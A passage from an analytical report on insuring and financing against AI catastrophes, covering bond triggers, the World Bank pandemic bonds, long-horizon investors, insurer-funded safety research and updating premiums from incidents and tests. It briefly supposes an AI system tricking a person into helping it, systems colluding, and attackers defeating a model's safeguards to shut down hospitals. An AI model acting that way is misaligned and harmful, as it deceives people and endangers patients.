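Court awards can take years. Maryland's claim over the Baltimore bridge took more than two years and ended in a settlement, so a bond that paid only on a judgment would have paid nothing. An AI bond would need to pay on settlements as well as judgments, and to hold investors' money past the maturity date while a case continued.

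Bonds triggered by measured events pay faster, but they create basis risk, the gap between what a bond pays and what its sponsor loses. Suppose a bond pays when a developer's service has been down for 24 hours. It would pay nothing if attackers used the model to shut down hospitals while the service ran normally, but it would pay in full if a power failure took the service offline for 30 hours and harmed nobody. The developer could also trigger the payout by switching the service off.

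With an industry-loss trigger, somebody has to decide which losses AI caused. A commenter on Reti and Weil's article asked how a contract would treat an AI system that tricks a person into helping it, or several systems from different developers acting together. Property Claim Services already declares a cyber attack a catastrophe when insured losses exceed $250 million (Pain, 2024, *Catalysing Cyber Risk Transfer to Capital Markets*). A similar count for AI would miss every loss that insurers had excluded from their policies, so as exclusions spread, a disaster of the same size would become less likely to trigger the bond.

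Reti and Weil suggest combining triggers. A technical failure would move the money into escrow, and a court would later confirm who should receive it. This would stop the bond from maturing before the court ruled, although victims would still have to wait for the ruling. The money would also have to go directly to victims, or a bankrupt developer's other creditors might claim a share.

No AI catastrophe bond had appeared by June 2026, which Leung and colleagues attribute to the lack of an accepted trigger. Possible triggers, such as an outage or the withdrawal of a faulty model, may have little connection with insured losses. Leung and colleagues expect pools of companies that use AI to form before a bond market does, because a trigger requires incident data that nobody has yet.

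### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

The 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa killed more than 11,000 people, and international aid arrived late. Jim Yong Kim, then president of the World Bank, wanted money to reach poor countries automatically in the next outbreak. In June 2017 the bank sold $320 million of catastrophe bonds and arranged $105 million of swaps, contracts that worked in much the same way. The reinsurers Swiss Re and Munich Re helped design the bonds, and donor governments paid the coupons.

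The table combines terms from the World Bank (2017) and from its *Fact Sheet* (2020) with the expected losses in Artemis' *IBRD CAR 111-112*.

| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds | $225 million | $95 million |
| Swaps | $50 million | $55 million |
| Diseases | Pandemic flu, coronaviruses | Ebola and its relatives, coronaviruses, three other fevers |
| Expected loss per year | 3.57% | 7.74% |
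| Coupon above LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate | 6.5% | 11.1% |
| Most that a coronavirus could take | 16.67% | 100% |
| Paid for COVID-19 | $45.8 million | $150 million |

Demand was so strong that the World Bank lowered the coupons before the sale. The prospectus ran to 386 pages. For a coronavirus, the bonds would pay only when all of these conditions held:

- At least 12 weeks had passed since the outbreak began.
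- It had caused at least 250 cases, and more than 20% of all cases were confirmed.
- At least 250 people had died in countries eligible to borrow from the World Bank.
- More than one country had at least 20 deaths.
- Cases in the eligible countries were growing exponentially.

Ebola returned to the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 and killed almost 2,300 people. By June 2019 the death toll was high enough for a payout of 60% of Class B investors' money, but the outbreak had not spread fast enough or far enough across borders, so the bonds paid nothing. A separate cash fund, spent at a committee's discretion, provided $61.4 million for this outbreak and a smaller one before it.

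COVID-19 met most of the conditions by late March 2020, but the first official calculation, reported on 9 April, found that cases were not growing fast enough. According to Artemis, China's slowing outbreak may have held down the combined growth rate, in which case China's success in containing the virus delayed help for poorer countries. A second calculation in mid-April found that the growth condition had been met on 31 March. On 27 April the World Bank divided $195.84 million among 64 countries, giving each between $1 million and $15 million. It finished transferring the money by the end of September and did not issue the bonds again.

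Larry Summers, a former US Treasury Secretary, called the World Bank's pandemic bonds "a dumb idea" in an email and compared them to insuring his toaster, according to Insurance Journal's *Why World Bank’s Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn’t Function as Hoped* (2020). Olga Jonas, who worked at the World Bank for three decades, argued that the triggers had to be late and complicated because investors wanted a low chance of having to pay. The bank already had billions of dollars for emergencies, and she thinks governments that can borrow should do so before buying insurance. She also wrote in 2019 that poor countries earn 25–88% a year on what they invest in basic human and animal health services (One Health Initiative's *Pandemic bonds*). The bonds could not pay for these services because their money was only for countries where an outbreak had already begun. In *Global health futures?* (2019),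 Erikson raised a broader worry about financing global health aid in ways that let investors profit.

Mukesh Chawla of the World Bank defended the bonds as a bridge between the start of an outbreak and the arrival of large-scale aid (Financial Advisor's *Investors Cash In on Ebola Bonds That Haven't Paid Out*). Munich Re and Swiss Re had both helped to sell the bonds. Munich Re's head of epidemic risk said the coupons were reasonable for the risk, and his counterpart at Swiss Re said a second attempt would be better. GlobalCapital's *Pandemic bond's failings don't invalidate ILS yet* argues that the bonds' bad design does not discredit catastrophe bonds in general.

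Donors paid $107.2 million in premiums and received $196 million, when on the modelled odds they could expect about $64 million back over three years. Those figures don't support the charge that investors fleeced them. Jonas's criticism of the timing is much harder to answer. The 12-week wait alone ruled out any payment before late March, which made it impossible to provide cash "with the first case", as Kim had promised. The payout was also tiny compared with the $160 billion the World Bank planned to spend on its COVID-19 response.

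An AI bond would face the same conflict between investors, who want a strict trigger, and victims, who need a quick one. It would also lack an equivalent of the World Health Organization (WHO), whose counts of cases and deaths determined whether the pandemic bonds paid out.

### Reading the odds from the price

Reti and Weil expect trading in AI bonds to combine what many investors know about the risk into one public price, a process called price discovery. The pandemic bonds offer some support for this. On 2 March 2020, some price sheets listed Class B bonds at 5 cents on the dollar, down from around 50 cents a week earlier. That was nine days before the WHO declared a pandemic, and more than six weeks before anyone confirmed that the bonds would pay out.

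On the same day, some price sheets showed Class A bonds at 75 to 80 cents on the dollar, a discount of at least 20%, although a coronavirus could reduce their value by no more than 16.67%. A flu pandemic in the bonds' remaining four months was too unlikely to explain the difference. Sellers were probably accepting low prices because hardly anyone wanted to buy, and thin trading would distort the price of an AI bond in the same way.

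A coupon is even harder to translate into odds, because it is the expected loss times a multiple that varies widely. If an AI bond sold with a 12% coupon, for example, the expected loss could be high or low depending on the multiple.

| If investors wanted the same multiple as for | Multiple | Implied expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| The 2017 pandemic bonds | 1.4–1.8 | 6.6–8.4% |
| Property catastrophe bonds in 2025 | 2.97 | 4.0% |
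| Beazley's latest cyber bond | 5.1–8.5 | 1.4–2.4% |
| Beazley's 2024 cyber bonds | 10.5–11.3 | 1.1% |

The same coupon could mean a total loss once in 12 years or once in 94. Multiples also do not always fall as a risk becomes familiar. The pandemic bonds were the first of their kind and had some of the lowest multiples. AM Best suggests that Beazley's multiple fell partly because the company had told investors more about its policies and models, which would change the price even if the risk stayed the same.

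Investors as a group can also misjudge risk. *Machine learning models for predicting catastrophe bond coupons using climate data* (2025) cites evidence that the market may systematically undervalue climate risk, which is far better understood than AI risk. Buyers of a new kind of bond often depend on one firm's model, as the pandemic bond investors did, so the price may mostly reflect that firm's estimate. The price also depends on the chance that the bond's trigger is met, which can differ from the chance of a disaster. If catastrophes had a 2% yearly chance, and a trigger caught 70% of them but also went off by mistake in 0.6% of years, investors would face the same 2% yearly chance of losing money as with a perfect trigger.

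Comparisons between developers are more promising. If two developers sold bonds on the same day with the same trigger and term, the multiples would be similar, so coupons of 14% and 10% would mean investors thought the first developer about 40% more likely to cause a payout. If the safety index set the coupons instead, the bonds' trading prices would show whether investors agreed with the index.

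### Losing money when AI shares fall

Reti and Weil accept that an AI catastrophe, unlike a hurricane, would probably make AI shares fall at the same time as bondholders lost money. Trout and colleagues note that the leading AI companies account for about three quarters of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT's release. The pandemic bonds had this problem too. Dirk Schmelzer, whose firm bought some of them, said it would probably have invested in a new series only if COVID-19 had been excluded.

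Reti and Weil respond that investors could buy the bonds and bet against technology shares. That hedge may cost more than the bond pays. Suppose an investor holds $100 million of AI bonds with a 12% coupon and expects a triggering catastrophe to cut AI shares by 40%. To recover the full $100 million, the investor must bet against $250 million of shares. If those shares return an average of five percentage points a year more than cash, the bet loses an average of $12.5 million a year, while the coupon brings in $12 million. Options that pay only in a crash might be cheaper, but their sellers would also charge for the risk of the catastrophe.

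Correlation is still more likely to raise the price than to prevent a sale. Pain reports that investors worried about cyber attacks hitting many financial assets at once but bought cyber bonds anyway, at high coupons. A pension fund could also put a small sum into AI bonds without hedging, since any loss would be small compared with the fall in its shares. Finding buyers for $500 million of bonds therefore seems feasible. Raising the tens of billions that would matter in a catastrophe would require many more investors to accept losing money on their bonds and shares together.

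### When nobody buys

Reti and Weil argue that if AI bonds failed to sell at plausible prices, this would suggest that the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. But sales fail for many other reasons. No new cyber catastrophe bond had reached the main market in 2026 by early September. *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time* (Evans, 2026) attributes this to conditions in the wider insurance market, not to a lack of investor interest. Reinsurance was cheap and plentiful, so insurers had less need of bonds.

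If an AI bond failed to sell, that would be only weak evidence that the risk is high, because investors might have distrusted the trigger, disliked the bond's correlation with their shares or not wanted to spend months studying a small deal. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk is high, and that a first AI bond would fail to sell 90% of the time if it is and 70% of the time if it isn't. After a failed sale, the regulator should raise its estimate only to 24%. A successful sale would not be very reassuring either, because investors rushed to buy the pandemic bonds less than three years before COVID-19.

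The sponsor could learn more by publishing the bids. If investors asked for 25% when the sponsor had hoped to pay 12%, the bids would at least show how far apart the two sides were. If investors bought four developers' bonds but refused a fifth developer's bond with the same terms, the most likely explanation would be something about that developer.

Trout and colleagues doubt that the market alone could price the bonds correctly, because developers know far more about their models than investors do. Someone would still have to do a costly risk assessment before a bond could be sold. In their view, bonds "cannot substitute for the machinery of standard setting, underwriting, and auditing". Trout works for an AI insurer, and so has the opposite commercial interest to Reti. Weil is one of the report's many co-authors, though only Trout is responsible for all its claims.

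The two proposals overlap because Reti and Weil's bonds depend on an index built from audits. But if auditors could produce an index reliable enough to set coupons, insurers could use it to set premiums and regulators could use it to set safety requirements, even if no one sold the bonds.

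## Who has a long enough horizon to pay for protection in advance

Someone has to pay for flood walls, vaccine factories and tests of AI models years before they prove useful. An institution has a financial reason to pay for them only if it expects to still bear the loss when the protection starts to work. Investors in a catastrophe bond also put up money before a disaster, but that money sits in a Treasury fund and does nothing to prevent one.

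### What a long horizon is worth

Suppose some protection costs $100 million now and cuts expected losses by $15 million a year for 20 years. The savings add up to $300 million, but an institution values money due later at less than money today, because it could invest today's money in the meantime. The yearly rate at which it marks down future money is its discount rate, r. In millions of dollars, the savings are worth

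15 × [1 − (1 + r)^−20] / r

| Who pays the $100 million | Discount rate | What it recovers |
|---|---|---|
| An insurer that keeps the client for one year | Hardly matters | $15 million |
| An insurer with a 10% chance of losing the client at each renewal | 5% | $95 million |
| A holder for all 20 years | 5% | $187 million |
| A holder for all 20 years | 9% | $137 million |
| A holder for all 20 years | 15% | $94 million |

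A holder that discounts future savings at 5% recovers its money in the ninth year, but one that discounts at 15% never does, because even savings that continued forever would be worth only $100 million today. A 15% rate is plausible because reinsurers have recently earned about that much on their equity, and protection has to compete with other uses of their money.

Losing clients has much the same effect as a high discount rate. The insurer that might lose its client at any renewal recovers about as much as a holder that is guaranteed all 20 years but discounts at 15%.

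The table also assumes that whoever pays for the protection bears the whole loss. If a policy limit reduced the insurer's share to 40%, the protection would save it only $75 million, even over 20 years at a 5% discount rate.

An institution's age is a poor guide to whether its horizon is long enough to pay for protection in advance. Munich Re has been in business since 1880, but most of its clients can leave at the end of the year.

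### From reinsurers to governments

| Institution | How long its promises last | How heavily it discounts the future | Whether it would bear a distant loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinsurer | Mostly one year | Shareholders want 8–10% a year | Only if it renews the contract, and up to its limit |
| Life insurer | Often decades | Less, because it backs its promises with long-term bonds | Yes, if policyholders die early |
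| Defined-benefit pension fund | Decades | Less, for the same reason | Yes, through its investments |
| Sovereign wealth fund | No end date | Little in principle | Yes, for the part of the economy it owns |
| Government | No end date | Little, because it can borrow cheaply | Yes, through lost taxes and aid to victims |

Reinsurers have a good reason to keep their contracts short. *Mitigation of Long-Term Risks and the Role of Insurance* (He and Faure, 2023) cites the economist David Cutler's point that the further ahead an insurer promises cover, the worse it can forecast even the average loss. Pooling does not help, because a wrong forecast affects every policy at once. A reinsurer that fixed a price for AI risk until 2046 would be pricing the risk of models that nobody has designed yet. A one-year contract lets it stop covering a risk it has mispriced, but also gives it little to gain from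 protection that takes ten years to pay off.

Insurers do pay for prevention when the benefit comes quickly. In May 2025, Swiss insurers covered the cost of evacuating households from the village of Blatten before part of a glacier collapsed onto it, and the saving came within the policy year. The chairman of Zurich Insurance Group gave the evacuation as an example in GlobalMarkets' *Urgent action needed to prevent an uninsurable future*.

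Life insurers come closer to passing the test. An insurer that sold a 30-year policy cannot cancel it when a new virus appears, so it would gain from anything that made a pandemic less likely over those 30 years. The gain is smaller if the insurer also sells annuities, which pay people an income until they die, because early deaths reduce what it owes annuity holders.

A defined-benefit pension scheme that enrols a 25-year-old today may still be paying that person in 2090. But most of the money in the largest pension markets is in defined-contribution plans, where the savers have the long horizon and the institution bears none of the loss.

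Norway's Government Pension Fund Global, the largest sovereign wealth fund, has perhaps the longest horizon of any investor. Its chief executive, Nicolai Tangen, called it "a generational fund" when he addressed parliament in May 2026, but he also had to explain why it had trailed its benchmark index for a third year running, by 0.28 percentage points in 2025 (Tangen 2026, *Norges Bank's management of the Government Pension Fund Global*). Spending on protection would immediately lower the fund's return relative to that index, while any benefit would raise the index as well as the fund.

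Governments have the strongest case in principle for paying in advance, since they last indefinitely and bear losses across the whole economy, but ministers face elections every few years. In a speech published by the Australian Treasury (2026), the minister Andrew Leigh discussed why markets and governments are both likely to spend too little on preventing human extinction, including from AI. Much of the benefit would go to people not yet born and people in other countries, who don't vote in the elections that decide the budget.

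### The universal owner

A fund that owns a small share of almost every listed company cannot escape economy-wide damage by selling individual holdings. Writers on corporate governance have called such a fund a universal owner since the 1990s, and they argue that it should act against dangers to the whole market even at some cost to particular companies it owns. *Universal Owners and Climate Change* (Gosling, 2024) gives the example of an investor with shares in oil and food companies. If climate change would cost the food companies more than cutting emissions would cost the oil companies, the investor gains by pressing for the cuts. Jon Lukomnik and James Hawley, who advocate the idea, list AI among these market-wide risks.

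The argument can be strong for a very large fund. Norway's wealth fund is worth $2.3 trillion, according to The Next Web's *Norway’s $2.3 trillion wealth fund objects to John Elkann’s reappointment*. If an AI catastrophe wiped out a fifth of that, the fund would lose $460 billion. A safety programme that cost $100 million a year would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of the catastrophe by about 0.02 percentage points, say from 1% to 0.98%. If it lowered the chance by more than that, the fund could expect to gain even if it paid the whole bill and every other investor benefited for free.

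Railpen, which manages Britain's railway pensions, has a little over £34 billion, roughly a fiftieth as much. For Railpen to break even alone, the same programme would have to cut the yearly chance by more than one percentage point, which is impossible if the chance is 1%. Railpen would need to share the cost with dozens of other funds, and each fund would do better if the others paid and it didn't.

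Gosling proposes two tests for when the universal owner argument justifies action. There must be credible evidence that reducing the risk would improve the fund's overall risk-adjusted returns, and evidence that investors can reduce the risk without excessive cost to their clients. He finds problems on both tests with the goal of limiting global warming to 1.5°C.

For AI, the result of the first test depends on what the fund asks for. Norway's fund earned 1,614 billion kroner from the seven largest US technology companies in five years, so slowing AI down could cost it more than it saved. Paying for research that made the same models safer would not reduce its returns in this way. The second test is harder, because nobody has measured how much $100 million of safety research lowers the chance of a catastrophe. The spending would break even if it lowered that chance by only 0.02 percentage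 points, but an estimate of no reduction would also be hard to refute.

Gosling reviews several other objections from legal scholars. Roberto Tallarita points out that financial markets discount heavily, so a fund that maximised the value of its portfolio would give too little weight to distant harm. At a discount rate of 9% a year, a loss 50 years away counts for little more than 1% of its size. Tallarita also finds that India, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America, with more than half the world's people, supply only 8% of the revenue behind the 30 largest exchange-traded funds run by the asset manager BlackRock. A disaster confined to those regions would have little effect on such a fund.

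Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock note that company directors owe duties to their own company. The board of an AI developer could not easily justify holding back a profitable model on the grounds that its release might hurt its shareholders' other investments.

Most funds also act through hired asset managers. *Universal Ownership in the Anthropocene* (2019) argues that these managers' incentives discourage them from preventing catastrophic risks, so universal owners in effect finance conduct that harms their own interests. A manager who presses a company to change bears the full cost, while rivals who hold the same shares benefit just as much.

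### What large funds have done about AI

In the 2023 position paper *Responsible artificial intelligence*, Tangen and Smith Ihenacho wrote that AI would probably bring "severe and uncharted risks" as well as great opportunities. They said the Norwegian fund would benefit from comprehensive regulation and certainty about who is liable, and they wanted extra controls on systems that could do especially severe harm. Their position applies the universal owner argument to AI and supports the clear liability rules that insurers need.

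Since then, funds have worried more publicly about the price of AI companies than about harm from AI. Tangen told parliament that the fund's ten largest holdings, seven of them US technology firms, made up 21.3% of its shares, a higher concentration than ever before. *如何回避AI？*, 赵's account of Bloomberg's reporting, describes pension and sovereign funds struggling to find any investment free of AI. It cites an Invesco survey of 90 sovereign wealth funds, more than half of which named market concentration as the main risk in AI investments. A fall in share prices is a danger to pensions, but a fund can prepare for it without making any AI model safer.

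Railpen's *Achieving effective AI governance* calls Railpen a universal owner with a duty to act on risks to the economy "for decades into the future", yet it covers only short- and medium-term risks because it considers the long-term ones "virtually unknown". That is sensible in a guide for questioning companies this year, but if an investor with a horizon of several decades sets aside long-term risks, investors with shorter horizons are unlikely to address them.

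Funds can also vote. Nolan (2026), in *World’s largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight*, reported that the Norwegian fund backed a proposal that Alphabet, Google's parent company, disclose more about the risks of governments using its AI and cloud services. The proposal failed in June 2026, as did the other nine shareholder proposals. Alphabet's founders hold shares with ten votes each. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) recalculated the results without those shares and found that the AI proposal would still have failed. Only the results on executive pay and on giving every share one vote would have changed.

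Meta's shareholders rejected all ten proposals on their ballot in May, including five that the Norwegian fund had supported. UAO Research (2026), a site that drafts its articles with AI assistance, reports that the most popular AI proposal received about 27% of the votes and that Mark Zuckerberg controls about 61%. If those figures are right and Zuckerberg opposed the proposal, roughly 70% of the other votes were in favour. Outside investors may therefore already agree on more oversight but lack the votes to get it.

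Talking to companies may achieve more. Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs the Norwegian fund, looked at 59 companies it had pressed to set net zero emissions targets. It found that 17%, or about ten companies, had adopted science-based targets, a higher rate than among similar companies it had not approached. The numbers are small and the fund assessed its own work, but the result suggests that a patient shareholder can persuade some boards when it asks for something specific. AI safety has no equally well-established target that a fund could ask companies to adopt.

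The fund has also limited its own influence on governments, which leaves it few ways to ask for the good AI regulation it has said it would gain from. It does not approach members of parliament or foreign governments, and it stays out of coalitions aimed mainly at policymakers. It does answer official consultations, 34 in 2025, but the subjects it lists are company reporting, corporate governance, shareholder rights, and climate and nature.

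### Policies and loans that last as long as the protection

The economists Howard Kunreuther and Erwann Michel-Kerjan propose lengthening the insurance contract. An insurer would sell flood or earthquake cover for several years and attach it to the house instead of the owner, so that it stayed in force when the house changed owners. In the example above, an insurer with a 20-year policy could pay for the $100 million protection and be sure of collecting the savings.

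Longer policies would also deal with people's tendency to buy disaster insurance just after a disaster and drop it when nothing happens. He and Faure report that many Californians bought earthquake cover after the 1994 Northridge earthquake, but that buyers had cancelled many of the new policies a month later, once daily life resumed. US officials once estimated that only 27% of households in high-risk flood areas had flood insurance, although the government subsidised it. Businesses are short-sighted too. In May 2018, about a year and a half before COVID-19 appeared, Munich Re and the technology firm Metabiota launched a policy that covered losses from epidemics, and nobody bought it.

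He and Faure give no results from any programme that sells multi-year disaster policies to households. The nearest working examples are catastrophe bonds, which fixed the price of cover for two years for Axis and three for the World Bank. Those terms are too short to recover the cost of the protection in the example, which takes nine years even at a 5% discount rate. To make longer terms possible, He and Faure want governments to act as reinsurers of last resort, covering losses that private insurers cannot carry over so long a period. They prefer this to direct aid for victims because people in countries with generous disaster aid, such as Germany and Italy, have bought less insurance than people in Britain, where the state refuses to pay.

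An AI developer might not want a policy that fixed its terms for 20 years, and its insurer should not offer one when the models change within months. They could instead agree to renew the policy for several years without fixing the price. The insurer would then have some reason to invest in the developer's safety. It would have less reason than under a fixed price, because the developer would expect its premium to fall as its risk fell.

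Kunreuther also proposes a loan, which the owner uses to pay for the protection and repays out of a lower premium. He told a conference, as reported in Artemis' *Re/insurance can mitigate & protect against “new era of catastrophes”*, that for cost-effective measures the premium reduction will "by definition" exceed the yearly cost of the loan. In the running example, $100 million borrowed for 20 years at 5% costs $8 million a year, and a premium cut of $15 million would cover that almost twice over. At 15% the loan costs $16 million a year, so the premium cut would no longer cover it.

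Such loans could work, judging by the prices that Michigan's petrol stations faced. Repayments on a thirty-year loan at 5% for the extra cost of a double-walled tank would be at most about $195 a year, while the tank would lower premiums by about $345 a year if the saving were the same every year.

If the owner borrows to pay for protection, the insurer does not need a long horizon, because the lender is the one repaid over time. The owner can change insurers every year and still get the discount, as long as each insurer prices to risk. Where insurance covers most of the loss, a loan is the cheapest way to deal with short insurance contracts.

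Lending against future premium savings doesn't work for an AI catastrophe, because insurance covers so little of the loss. The developer with $2 billion of cover would save only $10 million a year in premiums by taking the $300 million precaution, and no lender could collect from the other people the precaution protected. Kunreuther's "by definition" claim holds only if the premium reflects the whole saving, including the benefit to those other people.

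### Resilience bonds and infrastructure funds

A resilience bond applies the logic of the loan to a catastrophe bond. Suppose a city pays investors a 6% coupon on $200 million of flood cover, and a new flood wall would lower the risk enough for them to accept 4%. The city would save $4 million a year and could pledge that saving to whoever finances the wall. At 5% interest, 20 years of savings would repay a loan of about $50 million. But if the bond lasts three years and nobody can be sure of the price of the next one, the city can safely pledge only three years of savings, which would repay about $11 million.

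That may be why projects under this name mostly rely on other sources of repayment. In 2018, investors including the insurer CSAA put $4 million into the first Forest Resilience Bond, which financed thinning overgrown forest in California to reduce wildfires. The state and a local water agency agreed to repay them. The arrangement worked because the water agency could expect to be in the same valley for decades and knew what a severe fire would do to its reservoirs.

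The Insurance Development Forum, a partnership between insurers and public bodies, secured an initial $340 million for its Infrastructure Resilience Development Fund, GlobalMarkets reported at the launch. The fund finances infrastructure in developing countries that can withstand disasters. An insurer that invests in such a fund earns its return from the projects, even if another company insures them in ten years. The amount raised shows that investors will back resilient roads and power lines, but it will take years to learn how much damage the projects prevent.

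AI safety has no obvious source of revenue like tolls or electricity bills. A testing laboratory can charge developers for its services, but if a researcher discovers how to stop models from helping to design viruses, any developer can use that knowledge without paying for it.

### Research that rivals can use for free

Insurers have faced this problem before. Suppose the $100 million in the example pays for research instead of a wall, and ten insurers of equal size share the saving of $15 million a year. An insurer that paid the full amount itself would recover only about $19 million over 20 years at 5%, even if it never lost a client. If all ten contributed $10 million, each would nearly double its money. But each would do better by contributing nothing and using the results, so the research may never happen.

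Competition further weakens an insurer's incentive to pay for protection in advance. Once claims fall for everyone, insurers cut premiums to win business, and much of the saving passes to customers. Even an insurer with a large market share might keep the benefit for only a year or two.

Insurers have nonetheless paid for shared research when losses were large and frequent enough. They set up Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to study the fire hazards of electricity, and it went on to write standards and certify products. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist also cite the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers founded in 1959, nearly a decade before the US government took up road safety. The institute rated cars on crash protection and lobbied for airbags. All three writers have worked for AIUC, the AI insurance company.

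They credit the institute with contributing to a 90% fall in road deaths per mile during the twentieth century. Most of that fall came before 1959, so the figure greatly overstates what the institute could have done. Its crash ratings are better evidence of its influence, since they gave carmakers a commercial reason to redesign cars that the law already allowed them to sell.

Both bodies found ways to limit free-riding. Manufacturers pay Underwriters Laboratories to certify their products, so the insurers did not have to keep funding it. Car insurers jointly fund the highway institute, which costs little compared with their yearly crash claims.

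Trout and colleagues want insurers and reinsurers to create a similar institute for AI, which would study failures that could hit many policyholders at once and develop shared methods for making AI agents safe. They accept that some of this work is a public good, so insurers will have to coordinate to produce it. They also cite the Closed Claims Project, which used pooled medical malpractice claims to improve practice and, by their account, helped sharply reduce deaths.

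An institute of this kind could do for everyday AI failures what the Closed Claims Project did for medicine, because insurers will have plenty of claims to study and a direct interest in reducing them. Catastrophes are different in two ways. A driver who buys a car with a good crash rating is protecting their own family, but a company that chose an AI model for its low risk of catastrophe would mostly be protecting strangers. Insurers can also exclude AI losses from their policies instead of paying for research to prevent them, while car insurers had to pay for crashes whether or not they supported the institute.

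### Who has paid for AI safety work

No large insurer, pension fund or sovereign wealth fund is known to have announced a sum for research on preventing AI catastrophes. Insurers that sell AI cover do pay to test the systems they insure, but that spending protects their own policies and they rarely publish the amount. Employees of the insurers QBE and Generali and the broker Aon helped write or review the report by Trout and colleagues, contributing staff time towards shared standards.

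Long-horizon investors have mostly supported guidance for other investors. The research institute of CPP Investments, which manages Canada's national pension fund, began working with the World Economic Forum in 2022 on what became the Forum's *Responsible AI Playbook for Investors* (2024). The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Role of Investors in AI Governance* (2026) drew on six roundtables with 62 institutional investors from 12 countries. It found that people working on AI governance have so far paid little attention to what investors could do.

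The Norwegian fund already pays for outside research. Its 2025 list includes conferences and studies on climate finance, biodiversity loss, scarce natural resources and chief executives' pay, at universities such as Cambridge and New York and at the US National Bureau of Economic Research. Nothing on the list concerns AI safety. The fund chooses subjects where it needs to understand better how governance and sustainability affect its financial risks and returns. AI, which Tangen calls the most important development in the world, seems to qualify. A programme of $100 million a year would cost about 0.004% of the fund's value.

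## Changing premiums and requirements as evidence arrives

One-year contracts discourage insurers from funding long-term protection, but they also let insurers correct their terms every year. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* treats this as one of the main attractions of insuring frontier AI, because insurers could change what they charge and require as they learned how dangerous the technology was. Governments find this hard because of the Collingridge dilemma. They could easily change a technology while it is young, but by the time they know what harm it will do, too many people depend on it for them to change it easily.

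An insurer can revise a policy's price, conditions, and maximum payout. The table gives examples for a frontier developer.

| Evidence | Example | Likely change |
|---|---|---|
| An incident | Attackers use the developer's model to shut down a hospital | A higher price, and a lower limit if the same method would work on many hospitals |
| A near miss | Attackers get past the model's safeguards, but hospital staff stop them | A higher price until the developer fixes the weakness |
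| An audit | Too many employees can copy the model | A condition that the developer restrict access within 60 days |
| A test | Independent testers defeat the safeguards less often than last year | A lower price or a higher limit |

### Inspections at nuclear plants

American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), the nuclear liability pool, revises its terms without waiting for accidents. Its engineers and radiation specialists inspect plants and review unusual events and planned modifications, according to ANI's *Engineering*. Their findings help set the rating that determines whether a plant pays a surcharge, and a better rating at a later inspection can remove it. The engineers also recommend ways to make a loss less likely or less severe. ANI's *Engineering for Safety* says they keep in touch with federal inspectors and the industry's own inspection body, partly to avoid duplicating work.

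ANI also adjusts what owners pay according to the whole industry's claims. Part of each premium goes into a reserve, and the pool refunds money from it when claims stay low. An accident at one plant would therefore shrink every owner's refund, while a plant's engineering rating affects only that plant.

The surcharge is small compared with what a reactor earns. A 20% surcharge on the average premium of $1.1 million for a site with one reactor would be $220,000 a year. A 1,000-megawatt reactor selling electricity at $40 per megawatt-hour takes in that much in five and a half hours. Owners probably worry more about the federal regulator, which can order a reactor to shut down, than about the surcharge.

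### What five quiet years prove

ANI relies on inspections because accidents are too rare to learn from. A Bayesian calculation, which combines a starting estimate with new evidence, shows how slowly an underwriter would learn from disasters alone.

Suppose the underwriter thinks an AI disaster happens on average once in 100 years, but isn't sure. A gamma distribution, which is a curve over possible yearly rates, can express both the estimate and the doubt. With a shape of 0.5 and a rate of 50, the underwriter is about as confident as someone who had seen half a disaster in 50 years. New evidence then changes the estimate to

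disasters per year = (0.5 + disasters seen) / (50 + years watched)

The starting figure is 0.5/50, or 1% a year. Five years without a disaster lower it only to 0.5/55, about 0.91%. One disaster during those five years raises it to 1.5/55, about 2.7%.

The size of the revision depends on how firmly the underwriter held the first estimate.

| Confidence in the starting estimate of 1% | After five quiet years | After one disaster in five years |
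|---|---|---|
| Firm (shape 5, rate 500) | 0.99% | 1.2% |
| Moderate (shape 0.5, rate 50) | 0.91% | 2.7% |
| Weak (shape 0.05, rate 5) | 0.50% | 10.5% |

Estimates for AI belong near the bottom of the table, so a first disaster could multiply them many times, much as the 2001 attacks did for terrorism. Quiet years may also deserve less weight than the formula gives them. If only the latest year is evidence about the models now in use, five quiet years count as one, and the moderate estimate falls only to 0.98%.

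Near misses and tests are more informative because there can be many more of them. The earlier estimate for the attack on hospitals, also 1% a year, came from multiplying two attempts a year by a 5% chance of beating the developer's safeguards and a 10% chance of then shutting the hospitals down. An underwriter can check the first two figures before any disaster occurs. The next table starts from loose estimates of one breach of the safeguards in ten years and one success in 20 test attacks.

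| What the underwriter learns | Revised chance of disaster per year |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1.0% |
| Five years pass without a breach | 0.67% |
| Three breaches in five years, none of which shuts the hospitals | 2.7% |
| Testers get past the safeguards in 4 of 200 realistic attacks | 0.45% |
| Testers get past the safeguards in 20 of 200 realistic attacks | 1.9% |

Three near misses raise the estimate about as much as one real disaster did. The true increase would be slightly smaller, because three failed attacks are also weak evidence that the 10% figure is too high. The 200 test attacks might take a week, but they would miss any method the testers didn't think of and wouldn't measure how well the hospitals would cope.

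The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already grades near misses this way. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost through the lid of the reactor vessel. Nobody was hurt, and the commission later estimated that the corrosion had about a 6 in 1,000 chance of leading to core damage.

### Databases of AI incidents

Underwriters can't learn from near misses that nobody reports. Trout and colleagues propose three sources of reports. The government would require companies to disclose severe AI incidents, as US securities rules already do for cyber incidents. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would collect voluntary, anonymised reports of other failures. Insurers would pool their claims data, as some large cyber insurers have done since 2021 through a company called CyberAcuView. CSIS also wants a database at NIST, which it describes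 as the cheapest of its four recommendations, and says the other three depend on it.

Both proposals for NIST copy the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots and air traffic controllers send accounts of their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names and cannot punish them. An AI insurer that raised premiums after near misses would badly need a similar system. On $1 billion of cover, with the full amount set aside at the cost of capital used earlier, the three breaches in the table would raise a developer's premium from $60 million to about $77 million a year, so the developer could save about $17 million a year by not reporting them.

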